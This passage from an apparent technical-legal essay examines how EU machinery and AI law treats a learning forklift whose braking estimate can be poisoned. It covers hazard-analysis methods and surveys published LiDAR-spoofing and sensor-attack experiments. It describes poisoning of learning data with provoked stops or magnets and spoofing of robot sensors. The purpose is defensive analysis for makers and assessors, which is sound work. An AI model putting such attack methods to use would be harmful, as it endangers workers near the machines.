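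Even the lenient reading is quite demanding, because the word "could" means the maker has to show in advance that the machine can't reach a dangerous setting. Noticing one and correcting it afterwards isn't enough. The table applies both readings to the forklift, whose field must be 1.93 m long to be safe on a wet floor.

| Design of the forklift | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
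| The field stays at 1.93 m, and the truck uses its learned estimate only to slow down for pallet racks | Allowed | Allowed |
| The truck may learn to lengthen its field beyond 1.93 m but never to shorten it below that | Forbidden | Allowed if the maker shows that a longer field creates no new hazard |
| The field may vary from 1.6 m to 1.93 m as the truck learns | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless the truck can reliably tell which floor it is on |

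The two readings give the same answer for the third row, the design the warehouse owner wants, and differ only on the second. The second design is useful because, when the tyres wear, a truck that can lengthen its field will extend it towards the distance now needed, while a fixed field stays too short until somebody services the truck. The strict reading would prohibit a change that makes people safer, which is a good reason to doubt it.

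A longer field can also cause harm. If an attacker feeds the truck samples of 0.5 m/s² and the estimate has no lower limit, the field grows towards 4.6 m. The truck then brakes hard for every rack post, which could throw off its load, and section 1.2.1 also requires that nothing the machine is holding falls off. So the maker needs a lower limit on the estimate as well as the upper one.

For machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy, Annex III adds that the control system must not take them beyond their "defined task and movement space". This helps with a route planner that learns to leave its permitted area, but does little about braking, because a truck whose field is too short can hit somebody while doing its permitted task in its permitted aisle. It must also be possible to correct such a machine at all times, which for the forklift could mean a command that resets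 the estimate to 1.5 m/s².

The section on ergonomics also requires these machines, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way. A truck whose field changes from week to week could use a light to project the field onto the floor. Otherwise, workers who have learned how close they can walk may not know that the distance has changed.

### Risks the maker must foresee

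The general principles of Annex III require a risk assessment before sale, and for self-evolving machines it must cover the hazards of the intended evolution. The forklift's estimate is intended to change with the condition of the floor. One hazard the maker can easily foresee is that twenty stops on a dry floor raise the estimate just before the truck drives into a puddle.

Poisoning doesn't fit this description, because no maker intends its truck to evolve by learning from faked stops. It could perhaps count as foreseeable misuse, but the regulation defines this as use contrary to the instructions that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". That definition fits a driver standing on the forks better than it fits an attacker falsifying sensor data.

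Point (a) of section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand outside influences, whether intended or not, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by other people to bring about a hazardous situation. The duty applies "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", so a maker and an authority can disagree about how much protection is enough, as well as which attacks are foreseeable. A maker would find it hard to argue that an attack was unforeseeable if researchers had already published it for the same type of sensor, and much easier if nobody had ever tried it.

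Under Annex III, if the state of the art doesn't allow a maker to meet an objective, the maker must get as close to it as possible. This is weak support for giving the forklift only a partial defence against false data, even if nobody can fully protect a learning controller. A fixed field of 1.93 m is also part of the state of the art, and no number of faked stops can change it.

### Is a false reading from an intact sensor corrupted data?

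Section 1.1.9 is about protection against corruption. Makers must identify the software and data that are critical for the machine's compliance and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". If the braking estimate sets the protective field, both the estimate and the samples behind it are surely critical data. But it isn't obvious what corrupts them. Consider three ways to make the truck overestimate its brakes:

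| Attack | Does section 1.1.9 cover it? | Does section 1.2.1(a) cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody breaks into the server and edits the stored samples | Yes | Yes, if foreseeable |
| Somebody puts a magnetic device near the wheel, so that an intact sensor reports false speeds | Disputable | Yes, if foreseeable |
| Somebody steps in front of the truck again and again on the driest part of the floor, and every reading is correct | Hardly | Yes, if foreseeable |

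One could argue that the magnetic device corrupts data, because the regulation doesn't limit how corruption happens and someone has deliberately made the truck's critical data wrong. It would be odd to protect a number stored in a memory chip but not the same number a millisecond before it is stored.

The opposite argument relies on the rest of section 1.1.9, which covers devices that somebody connects to the machine, hardware that gives access to critical software, and evidence of interventions in that hardware and software. All of these concern an attacker who has gained access to the system. On this view, a sensor in a false magnetic field gives the truck misleading data but not corrupted data, because the sensor reports what it measured and nobody alters the report.

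The first argument seems slightly better for the magnet, because the reading is already false when the sensor produces it. The argument doesn't work for the third attack, which may also be the easiest to carry out. If the truck starts at the safe estimate of 1.5 m/s² and the design lets it learn up to 2.0, ten provoked stops on a dry floor raise the estimate to 1.83. The field shrinks to about 1.70 m, more than 20 cm too short for a wet floor, even though the data store contains only accurate measurements.

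In all three cases, section 1.2.1(a) still requires the maker to build a machine that withstands the attack, whether or not anything has been corrupted. The classification matters mainly for the evidence. A cybersecurity certificate under a recognised EU scheme gives a presumption of conformity with both sections, but only as far as the certificate covers their requirements. A certificate for encrypted connections and signed software wouldn't cover an attack involving a magnet or a pedestrian.

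The supporting documents also concentrate on corruption. IBF Solutions reports that CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, started work in 2024 on EN 50742, a standard on protection against corruption that is meant to cover the relevant parts of both sections. DGUV Test's *GS-IFA-M25* (2026) sets out principles for testing machines and safety components, which it says contain only the regulation's minimum requirements on corruption. A forklift could pass such a test and still learn the wrong behaviour from a well-protected sensor.

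### Records

Annex III requires two kinds of records that would help an investigator after an accident. The machine must keep a log of data about interventions and of the safety software versions loaded onto it since its first sale, for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep these data for one year. Both kinds of records are kept only to demonstrate conformity in response to a reasoned request from an authority.

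If the forklift's maker retrains the estimate monthly and sends it to the trucks, each value is probably an uploaded version, and five years of uploads amount to 60 dated entries. A truck that updates its own estimate produces up to 73,000 values a year. None of these is uploaded, so they seem to fall only under the one-year rule, although detecting slow poisoning in such a truck requires a longer record. If an attacker spreads faked stops over eighteen months, the truck may lawfully have deleted its records of the earliest ones before anybody gets hurt. A careful maker would keep the learning data for longer than the minimum.

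### The 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally also applied to learning machinery. Its Annex I lists product laws in two sections. For products under Section A laws, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly, in addition to the product law. For products under Section B laws, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the high-risk requirements can bind the maker only through the product law.

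*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now replace the AI Act requirements that no longer apply directly to machinery makers. It must do this by adding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under powers from the legislators. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules start for other regulated products. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

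The new requirements will only cover high-risk AI. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which still applies to machinery, an AI system that serves as a safety component is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment. The dispute over "self-evolving" therefore also affects whether the new requirements apply. On the wide reading, a forklift with a frozen neural network in its stop function must be assessed by a notified body, so its AI is high-risk. On the narrow reading, the maker does the assessment itself and the 2028 requirements don't apply.

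The amendment also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now performs a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the preamble, this excludes systems that solely optimise performance or provide convenience. The forklift's learned slowdown for pallet racks would be one of those. However, the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, so a maker can't avoid it merely by describing a braking system as a convenience.

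Until harmonised standards on high-risk AI exist for the Machinery Regulation, a system that complies with the relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act is presumed to conform to the AI requirements in that Regulation's Annex III. This helps manufacturers only once the AI Act standards exist, and their delay was one of the legislators' reasons for postponing the AI Act's deadlines.

The May 2026 guidance sheets from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery still describe the earlier arrangement, in which a notified body for machinery also checks the AI Act's technical requirements. Between January 2027 and August 2028, a notified body will probably have only the present Annex III to assess machines against.

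### What Article 15 of the AI Act would add

The delegated acts must reflect Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, among other provisions. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and is much more specific about learning than Annex III.

The article first covers feedback loops. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for later operations. The forklift has such a loop because a field that is too short triggers fewer of the stops that could correct the error. The provision would make little sense if all learning after sale were unacceptable under EU law, so it gives some support to the lenient reading of section 1.2.1. That support is limited because the AI Act also covers systems such as recruitment software, where a bad update would not physically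 injure anyone.

It then requires resilience against attacks by unauthorised third parties. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. If the Commission carries this wording over, the requirements for machinery would name both kinds of attack. It would also matter much less whether false readings from intact sensors count as corrupted data, because a speed signal faked with a magnet is an input designed to cause an error either way.

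Article 15 would still leave some gaps. It doesn't limit how much a given amount of false data may change a system, so an assessor couldn't use it to reject a truck that moves 20 cm too far after ten bad stops. The warehouse employee who provokes those stops on the dry floor may also be allowed there, so it's uncertain whether "unauthorised third party" covers them.

### Reasons for the move and an objection to it

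The legislators argue in the preamble that applying the two laws together might lead to overlaps, and that a sectoral approach suits the specific nature of machinery and simplifies the rules. The European Union also insists that the level of protection remain consistent with the AI Act. The argument has some merit, because a forklift maker already performs a risk assessment, keeps technical documentation and deals with market surveillance authorities. A second set of similar duties in different words would mostly add paperwork.

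A trade union would still have good grounds to object. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at the workplace, but that duty is not among the provisions that still apply to machinery, nor among those that the delegated acts must reflect. Annex III sets requirements for the design of machines, not for employers. General EU law on health and safety at work does require employers to inform workers about risks, so warehouse workers may still learn about the feature that makes the truck's behaviour change, but they lose the specific right to be told about it.

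Timing is another weakness. The legislators moved machinery out of the direct reach of AI Act requirements that were already law, but the Commission still has to write the replacement. Parliament or the Council can also block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if they extend the period. If the Commission misses the August 2028 deadline, learning machinery will have no equivalent of Article 15, and only the general duty to withstand foreseeable attacks will apply.

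### The United Kingdom

Great Britain implemented the old directive through the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008. The directive had no category for self-evolving behaviour, and the EU's new regulation doesn't automatically change British law. In Northern Ireland, EU machinery rules apply under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit arrangement for trade in goods there. A Birmingham maker selling its learning forklift in Belfast or Berlin is therefore subject to the new regulation's Annexes I and III.

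## Faults, performance limits and attacks in hazard analysis

EU machinery law requires manufacturers to foresee hazards, including some deliberate attacks, but lets them choose the method. Engineers use hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a machine could hurt someone. Many of its methods date from a time when the main worry was a broken part, but a learning forklift can misjudge its stopping distance even when every part works.

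### Three causes of the same bad sample

Suppose the truck brakes from 2 m/s on a wet floor and stops after 1.33 m. The correct sample is a deceleration of 1.5 m/s². If the wheel sensors count only 1.0 m, the truck calculates 2²/(2 × 1.0) = 2.0 m/s², which is the value for a dry floor.

One possible cause is a fault, meaning that some part of the machine doesn't do what its specification requires. For example, a loose connector might drop a quarter of the wheel pulses whenever braking shakes the truck.

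Another is a performance limit, where every part meets its specification but the function isn't good enough for the situation. On the wet floor, the wheels might lock and slide the last 33 cm without turning. The sensors count the turns of the wheels correctly, but the truck has travelled further than the wheels have turned.

In an attack, someone deliberately chooses the input or the conditions under which the machine measures it. An attacker might mount a magnetic device near the wheel so that the sensor misses a quarter of the pulses during braking.

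The update rule receives the same 2.0 in all three cases, but the maker needs different evidence for each. Failure rates and self-tests provide the evidence for the connector, and braking trials on many floors would reveal the sliding wheels. For the magnet, somebody has to work out what a person near the truck could reach and do.

An attack can also exploit a performance limit. For example, somebody could provoke stops in a dry aisle to make the truck's estimate wrong for the wet loading dock. A week of dry weather has the same effect, so keeping that person out of the warehouse would not fix the underlying problem. A truck that could recognise a wet floor would be safe in both cases.

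ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers performance limits as part of what the car industry calls the safety of the intended functionality. It applies to road vehicles, so a forklift maker may borrow its method but doesn't have to follow it. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun shining into a camera, and classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. They try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones.

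This classification can change as the controller learns. With an estimate of 1.5 m/s², a wet floor is harmless because the protective field is 1.93 m long. Once the estimate rises to 2.0 m/s², the same floor is hazardous. A wet floor correctly listed as harmless before release may therefore be hazardous a week later.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. A team lists each part, the ways in which it can fail, and what each failure would do to the machine. A few rows for the forklift might look like this:

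| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Possible detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel sensor | Counts too little distance | The field becomes too short | Comparison with another sensor |
| Brake | Slows the truck less than before | The field is too short until the estimate catches up | Trend in the samples |
| Data store | Returns an outdated value | The field is too short or too long | Checksum and time stamp |
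| Scanner | Misses a person | The truck doesn't brake | Internal self-test |

In one common version, the team scores each row from 1 to 10 for how severe the failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. The team then multiplies the three scores and deals with the highest products first. For example, a sensor failure scored 9, 2 and 4 has a product of 72.

The magnetic device fits in the sensor row because it has the same effect as the loose connector. The team can look up how often connectors come loose, but it has no such data for the magnet. If it enters a 1 for occurrence because nobody has tried this attack yet, the row's score drops to 36 and the hazard may never get attention.

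The stops that somebody provokes in a dry aisle don't fit into any row, because no part fails. An analyst could add "contains too many dry stops" as a failure mode of the data store. That would help, but the method doesn't lead anyone to the attack, so the analyst must already have thought of it.

### An STPA of the forklift

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from how a system is controlled instead of from its parts. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as control loops, look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, and ask what could cause each command.

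For the forklift, the losses are an injured person and a damaged load. One hazard is that the truck drives with a field shorter than its stopping distance. Another is that it brakes hard without need and throws off its load. The drawing contains two loops:

```
                new braking value
  Update rule ---------------------> Stop function <---- Scanner
       ^                                   |
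       | samples                           | brake command
       |                                   v
  Data store <---- Wheel sensors <---- Brakes and wheels
```

In the braking loop, the scanner reports a person, the stop function commands the brakes, and the truck's movement changes what the scanner measures next. The learning loop runs from the wheels through the sensors and the data store to the update rule, which controls the stop function.

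In STPA, a controller's "process model" is the information it holds about the thing it controls. The stop function's process model includes the braking value. If the update rule sets it too high, the stop function works as its programmers intended but uses a wrong value.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to both loops:

| Way of being unsafe | Brake command | New braking value |
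|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The truck doesn't brake for a person in the field | The value stays at 2.0 after the floor gets wet |
| Given when harmful | The truck brakes hard for a rack post and drops its load | The value rises above what the present floor allows |
| Wrong time or order | The truck starts to brake with too little distance left | Old dry samples arrive late and outweigh newer wet ones |
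| Wrong duration | The truck releases its brakes before it stands still | Not applicable, because a new value takes effect at once |

The learning column lists the cause of a dangerous entry in the braking column. The truck starts braking too late because the learned value rose too far, perhaps days earlier. An analyst who draws only the braking loop would look for a slow processor or a dirty scanner instead.

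The last step looks for causal scenarios and turns each one into a constraint, meaning a rule that the design has to enforce. These scenarios all pass through the data store or the update rule:

| Scenario | Possible causes | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors report too short a braking distance | Loose connector, sliding wheels, magnetic device | The truck may shorten its field only if a measurement that doesn't depend on the wheels confirms the distance |
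| The store holds mostly dry stops | Dry weather, somebody provoking stops in a dry aisle | A value learned on one floor may not shorten the field on another |
| The server mixes up samples from different trucks | Wrong truck number, forged sender | Each sample must carry a verified truck identity, tyre type and load |
| Samples arrive late or twice | Gaps in radio coverage, replayed messages | The update rule must use each sample once, in the order of measurement |
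| Somebody or something changes stored values | Software error, intruder | The update rule must reject any sample that fails an integrity check |
| A short field triggers few stops, so corrections don't arrive | The learning loop itself | The value must return to 1.5 unless recent stops support a higher one |

Most rows mix innocent and malicious causes, and the same constraint applies to both, which is the main attraction of STPA here. William Young and Leveson adapted the method to security as STPA-Sec, which keeps the steps and adds deliberate actions to the possible causes. A later variant, STPA-SafeSec, also connects the control loops to the actual computers and networks, so analysts can see which cable or radio link an attacker would need.

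The second constraint in the table is the hardest to enforce, because the truck would have to detect which floor it is on. If the maker caps the estimate at 1.5 m/s² instead, none of the six scenarios can make the field too short for any floor the maker foresaw.

Worn tyres remain a danger. With genuine samples, the learning function would lengthen the field as the tyres wear, but a stream of false 1.5 samples keeps it at 1.93 m. The truck is then no less safe than a conventional one with a fixed field, unless the owner has started to replace tyres less often because the truck adapts to wear. The analysis therefore adds a constraint that nobody may use the learning function as a reason to extend a service interval.

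STPA has weaknesses too. Its results depend on who does the analysis, and the method has no way to show that the list of scenarios is complete. It also doesn't produce numbers, so the table lists false samples as a cause but not how many an attacker would need.

### Why an attack has no PFH

The usual view is that attacks can't be included in the PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, because the calculation depends on assumptions that an attacker breaks.

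One assumption is that the failure rate is constant. According to IEC TS 63394 (2023), *Guidelines on functional safety of safety-related control system*, all the formulas in IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1 use the exponential distribution. If λ is the failure rate, the probability that a part has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), and a working part is as likely to fail in the next hour when it is old as when it is new. This assumption suits electronics fairly well. Mechanical parts wear out, so IEC TS 63394 adds calculations with the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can rise with age. But an attacker's decisions depend on motives, opportunities and the truck's defences, none of which is a property of the part.

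The calculation also assumes that two channels rarely fail together. Suppose a safety function has two channels, each with a dangerous failure rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and that a technician tests both every T = 10,000 hours. If either channel alone can stop the truck, then approximately

PFH = (1 − β)² · λ² · T + β · λ

The term with λ² covers independent failures of both channels between two tests. The other term covers common causes, such as heat or a surge in a shared power supply, that disable both channels at once. The beta factor β is the share of each channel's dangerous failures that have such causes. Engineers estimate it from the design, using criteria such as those in an annex to IEC 62061.

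| Beta factor | Independent failures (per hour) | Common causes (per hour) | PFH (per hour) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e |
| 100% | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c |

Even with a beta factor of 2%, common causes account for half of the total, and at 100% the second channel adds nothing. A magnetic device beside two identical sensors on the same wheel would disturb both, so the beta factor for that attack is close to 100%. Using different kinds of sensor makes the attack harder, but an attacker who knows the design can bring a second device.

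An attacker can also choose when a failure happens. If somebody stands in a truck's path during 1% of its working hours, a random failure has about a 1% chance of happening while a person is there, but an attacker can wait for that moment. The same attack may work on all 1,000 trucks in a fleet on the same afternoon, whereas random faults, such as a relay welding shut, don't occur in all of them at once.

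Insurers estimate how often burglaries happen even though burglars choose when to act, so deliberate acts can have a frequency. But insurers have many thousands of burglaries to count and can raise premiums the next year. A forklift maker has no comparable record of faked stops, and a certificate is supposed to remain valid for years.

A maker could try to estimate the attack rate from a period without attacks. If the rate were constant, about three million hours without an attack would show with 95% confidence that it is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of PL d. A fleet of 1,000 trucks collects those hours in seven months. But the estimate would become worthless once somebody posted a working attack method online.

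The Triton attack of 2017 shows why counting past attacks on safety controllers is of little use in predicting new ones. Attackers entered the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware on the safety controllers that shut the process down in an emergency. The intrusion was discovered after a comparison between redundant processors failed and the controllers stopped the process. Before 2017, an engineer who relied on past cases could have put the rate of such attacks at zero. Dividing the one case by all the hours that safety controllers have worked would give a rate above zero, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the next attack.

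The 2017 Triton attack makes it hard for a maker to argue that nobody would attack a safety controller, which matters under the EU rule on reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts. It is weaker evidence about the forklift's learning data, because the attackers changed the controllers' software over a network and didn't need false sensor signals. It also slightly supports redundancy, since comparing the processors exposed an imperfect attack.

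### Grading the attacker

If attacks have no rate, an assessor needs another way to decide how much protection is enough. One option is to grade the attacker. IEC 62443, the main series of standards on industrial control system security, defines four security levels, ranging from protection against casual or accidental misuse (level 1) to protection against highly motivated attackers with specialist skills and extensive resources (level 4).

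CENELEC's draft standard prEN 50742 (2025), *Safety of machinery – Protection against corruption*, applies a similar idea to machines. CENELEC states that the probability of a malicious attempt "cannot be predicted" and tells designers to ignore how likely a machine is to become a target. Designers instead estimate an attack potential from factors such as the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and the machine's exposure. Each safety function then gets a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3.

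The draft still refers to likelihood in places. It describes SRSL 2 as suitable where an attack "has a reasonable likelihood of occurring", and SRSL 3 where one is likely or almost certain. CENELEC presumably means the likelihood that an attempt would succeed, which other passages mention, but a designer could easily read the descriptions as a forecast of how often people will attempt attacks.

Each level brings requirements for authentication, integrity and the checking of input. The table shows how the input checks would handle a faked sample of 2.0 m/s² on a wet floor:

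| SRSL | Typical use | Required check of input data | Faked sample of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Completely isolated safety system | None | Passes |
| 1 | Low attack potential | Defined boundaries | Passes, because 2.0 is a normal dry value |
| 2 | Moderate attack potential | Syntax, meaning, format and data type | Passes |
| 3 | Significant or critical attack potential | Strict checks that also consider the context | Fails only if the truck has other information about the floor |

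The grading may not lead to protection against faked stops, whether the grade is low or high. A truck without a network connection might qualify for SRSL 0, although anybody in the aisle can hold a magnet to its wheel. If the designers count the aisle as exposure, the attack should get a high grade, since provoking stops takes no skill and is possible all day. SRSL 3 then requires unique logins, cryptographic checks and a secure start-up procedure, which help against an intruder on the network but not against a pedestrian. Levels 1 to 3 also require the machine to reveal physical tampering, for instance through a broken seal, but a magnet held to the outside leaves the seal intact.

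Security measures can also make the stop function worse. According to the draft, cryptography may lengthen a safety function's response time. If decrypting the scanner's messages adds 50 milliseconds, a truck at 2 m/s travels another 10 cm before it starts to brake, so the scanner's protective field has to extend 10 cm further.

### Treating the attack as certain

The other approach is to assume that the attack will happen and limit its effect. If an attacker controls every sample and the software keeps the estimate between 1.5 and 2.0, the attacker can at worst shorten the field to 1.6 m on a wet floor, which leads to a collision at 1 m/s. If the software instead keeps the estimate between 1.0 and 1.5, the field stays between 1.93 m and 2.6 m, so the attacker can cause needless stops but can't make the field too short for any foreseen floor.

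The certificate could claim separately that random hardware failures stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour and that no sequence of samples can shorten the field below 1.93 m. The second claim covers every possible sequence, so it doesn't depend on predicting anyone's behaviour, and a new attack on the sensors wouldn't affect it.

Deciding which attacks to assume is difficult. Somebody with pliers can cut a brake cable, and an intruder who rewrites the software can remove the limits on the estimate. If designers assumed that all such attacks were certain, they couldn't approve any forklift, including one that doesn't learn. They have to decide what the attacker can tamper with, and their view of what is likely will influence that decision.

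For the forklift, it is sensible to assume that false samples will occur and to grade the attacker's capability only for access to the software. Anyone can walk on the floor where the samples are collected, so trying to prevent every false sample is a poor use of effort. The maker can lock the interfaces to the software, and existing security standards help a lot with protecting it. This approach works less well for a neural network, because the maker may not know its worst response to false samples.

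### How the standards connect security to safety

The two main machinery standards leave security to other documents. ISO 13849-1 contains no specific security measures. It notes that security issues can affect safety functions and refers readers to ISO/TR 22100-4 and IEC/TR 63074. IEC 62061 also refers to IEC/TR 63074, which was replaced in 2023 by a technical specification, IEC TS 63074.

ISO/TR 22100-4 (2018), *Guidance to machinery manufacturers for consideration of related IT-security (cyber security) aspects*, explains why an ordinary risk assessment does not cover attacks. ISO 12100 includes honest mistakes in setting a machine's parameters but excludes intentional abuse, although ISO considers it reasonable for manufacturers to think about abuse too. The risk assessment should therefore cover a technician mistyping the forklift's braking value as 2.0, but a saboteur entering the same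 number belongs in a separate analysis.

The ISO report is mainly concerned with remote access. The connection that lets a maker tune a machine from its office also lets a criminal raise speeds or forces to dangerous levels. The equivalent on the forklift would be somebody sending a false braking value through the fleet server. The report defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system's services, resources or information. ISO took this definition from an American glossary but deleted the part about attempts to compromise a system's integrity. An employee who provokes stops in a dry aisle isn't an attacker under this definition, because they gain no access to anything.

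IEC TS 63074 (2023), *Security aspects related to functional safety of safety-related control systems*, defines an attack more broadly, as an assault on a system that "derives from an intelligent threat", which would include the employee. The specification selects the parts of IEC 62443 that matter for safety-related controls, such as authentication, system integrity and restricted data flow, and also covers wireless links, portable devices and remote access. It excludes deliberate changes to hardware, such as rewiring, and physical bypassing of a safety function. A magnet near the wheel changes no wiring, so this exclusion doesn't clearly apply. But the countermeasures hardly fit the magnet, even those against attacks through a direct physical connection, because it doesn't connect to anything.

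IEC TS 63074 also states that security threats can influence safety integrity, which it defines as the probability that a control system performs its safety functions satisfactorily. Together, these statements mean that an attack can lower this probability by an amount nobody can calculate. The PFH on a data sheet is therefore valid only as long as nobody interferes with the machine.

IEC TR 63069, a technical report on combining functional safety with security in industrial control, uses the concept of a security environment, a zone that security specialists protect and safety engineers assume is secure. This division of work is practical in a fenced plant with a guarded network. The floor where the forklift drives is hard to include in such a zone, because people walk on it all day and a firewall can't block a false magnetic field.

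Input validation is the requirement in IEC 62443 that most nearly addresses false signals, and prEN 50742 adopts it for manufacturers who prefer to follow that series. Under this route, a machine needs security level 2 in most areas and level 1 for restricted data flow and timely response to events. An input check can reject impossible values, such as a deceleration of 50 m/s², but not a plausible false reading about a wet floor.

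None of these documents has a specific requirement for false physical signals at an intact sensor or for data from which a machine learns. The definitions in prEN 50742 leave it unclear whether learning is an "intervention", meaning an action or event that changes software or data and thereby the machine's behaviour. Changes to calibration data or safety variables count as interventions, but normal operational changes to variables, as when somebody opens a safety gate, don't. An update to the braking value resembles both. A truck that updates the value at each of 200 stops a day must keep 365,000 records over the required five years if the updates are interventions, but needn't log them if they are normal operational changes.

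The draft defines corruption as an accidental or illegitimate modification of machine data that could lead to a hazardous situation. If that definition covers the magnet, it also covers wheels that slide on a wet floor, because the sliding accidentally changes the braking value. Almost every performance limit of a learning machine would then count as corruption, which CENELEC probably didn't intend.

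The text may have changed since the draft of December 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* (version of 5 October 2026), CENELEC has processed the comments on the draft, and national committees are voting on the final version. IBF describes two worked examples in the annex on threat modelling, a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane, and says more are being prepared for future versions. A vehicle that learns from its own stops would be a useful addition, because its designers would have to decide whether a true measurement that somebody has provoked counts as a threat.

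## What false sensor data has done to controllers in experiments

Published experiments help determine which attacks a maker must treat as foreseeable under EU law. Researchers have tested evasion on real sensors as well as in simulation, but most evidence on poisoning, which corrupts what a controller learns, comes from simulation and recorded data.

### Laser sensors on vehicles and robots

A LiDAR measures distances by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. An attacker can inject false reflections to make the LiDAR detect an object that isn't there, or remove real ones to hide an object.

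Many robots also use LiDAR to locate themselves by matching its measurements against a map they build as they move, a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), researchers attacked three SLAM programs on a rig resembling a mobile robot, with a VLP-16 LiDAR and an inertial sensor. Their laser equipment followed the rig as it moved and needed no access to its electronics or software. They compared the paths each program calculated with and without an attack, and the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all three. One of the programs, FAST-LIO2, failed even though it also uses the inertial sensor, which the researchers had not tampered with.

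The earlier *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a similar test on a ground vehicle with a VLP-32c LiDAR. The attack device can follow moving targets outdoors at up to 50 m, and it caused position errors of several metres. Removing points worked better outdoors than injecting false ones, although simulations had suggested the opposite. The researchers could inject false points into only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 scan layers. A manufacturer who had relied on the simulations would have defended first against the less effective attack.

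An attacker may be able to hide an object from LiDAR with a mirror instead of a laser. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers stood a 60 by 40 cm mirror between a vehicle and a traffic cone 4 m in front of it, and the cone vanished from the LiDAR data. The attack is cheap, but the test involved one small object and a stationary vehicle.

Position errors matter for the forklift because, under the hazard analysis, a braking value learned on one floor may not shorten the field on another. The truck needs its correct position to meet this constraint. Suppose it stores 2.0 m/s² for the dry aisles and 1.5 m/s² for the wet loading dock. If an attacker shifts its calculated position by a few metres, it may apply the aisle value at the dock and shorten its field from 1.93 m to 1.6 m. Poisoning the learning data could produce the same dangerous field, but this attack doesn't require changing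 that data.

These experiments are hard to compare because each team uses its own equipment and test course. *ATLAS* (2026) addresses this with a benchmark that adds emulated LiDAR attacks to driving data from the Waymo Open Dataset. The benchmark varies the number of false points, the width of the sector where real points disappear, and whether a phantom object moves with the vehicle or stays at the roadside. Because the drives are recordings, it can show that a program missed a pedestrian but not what the vehicle would have done next.

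The older work covers more kinds of sensor. The survey *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023) reports that researchers had used intense light to spoil camera images and blind LiDARs, and false GPS signals to mislead navigation systems. In *You Can't See Me* (2022), researchers hid objects from three detection programs that use LiDAR and three that combine several sensors. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on robotic vehicles, lists 103 ways a false sensor signal could lead to a wrong action and describes 77 of them as unexplored, so an assessor who asked only about demonstrated attacks would have missed most of them.

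A false reading doesn't always cause an accident. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces each attack through to the vehicle's behaviour. Hiding an object leads to a collision only if several conditions hold, including that the attack continues with few gaps and that the vehicle gives its LiDAR more weight than its other sensors. The second of these always holds for the forklift, because its stop function relies on only one scanner.

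### Safety-rated scanners

None of these LiDAR tests involved a safety-rated industrial scanner, the kind that monitors the forklift's protective field. The VLP-16 and VLP-32c are general-purpose LiDARs for mapping and navigation. A safety scanner has internal self-tests and a simpler task, because it only has to detect whether something is in the field. That may make it harder to deceive, but the success rates above can't show whether it is.

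*Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes a demonstrated attack on a mobile robot for industrial transport that did not tamper with the robot's safety-rated scanners. The scanners report to a safety controller, which cuts power to the motors when an object is too close. Poor security settings, including default passwords, let an attacker within radio range reach that controller and change its program. Afterward, the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The same access could disable the emergency stop. The manufacturer acknowledged the problem and fixed it.

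Of the machines in these experiments, this robot is the most similar to the forklift, and its failure had nothing to do with learning. A forklift maker with a limited budget should therefore secure the safety controller, using the existing standards, before defending the sensors against lasers and magnets. The maker would still have to deal with false samples afterwards, because an attacker needs no password to produce them with a magnet near the wheel.

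### Trained controllers and false measurements

Most of the LiDAR studies measure only the effects on perception or position, although *You Can't See Me* also shows the consequences in a driving simulator. Researchers mostly use simulation to study how false measurements affect a controller's decisions. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) tested controllers for electricity grids. Two of them, PPO and A2C, were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. A third, conventional controller planned its actions with a simplified physical model of the grid.

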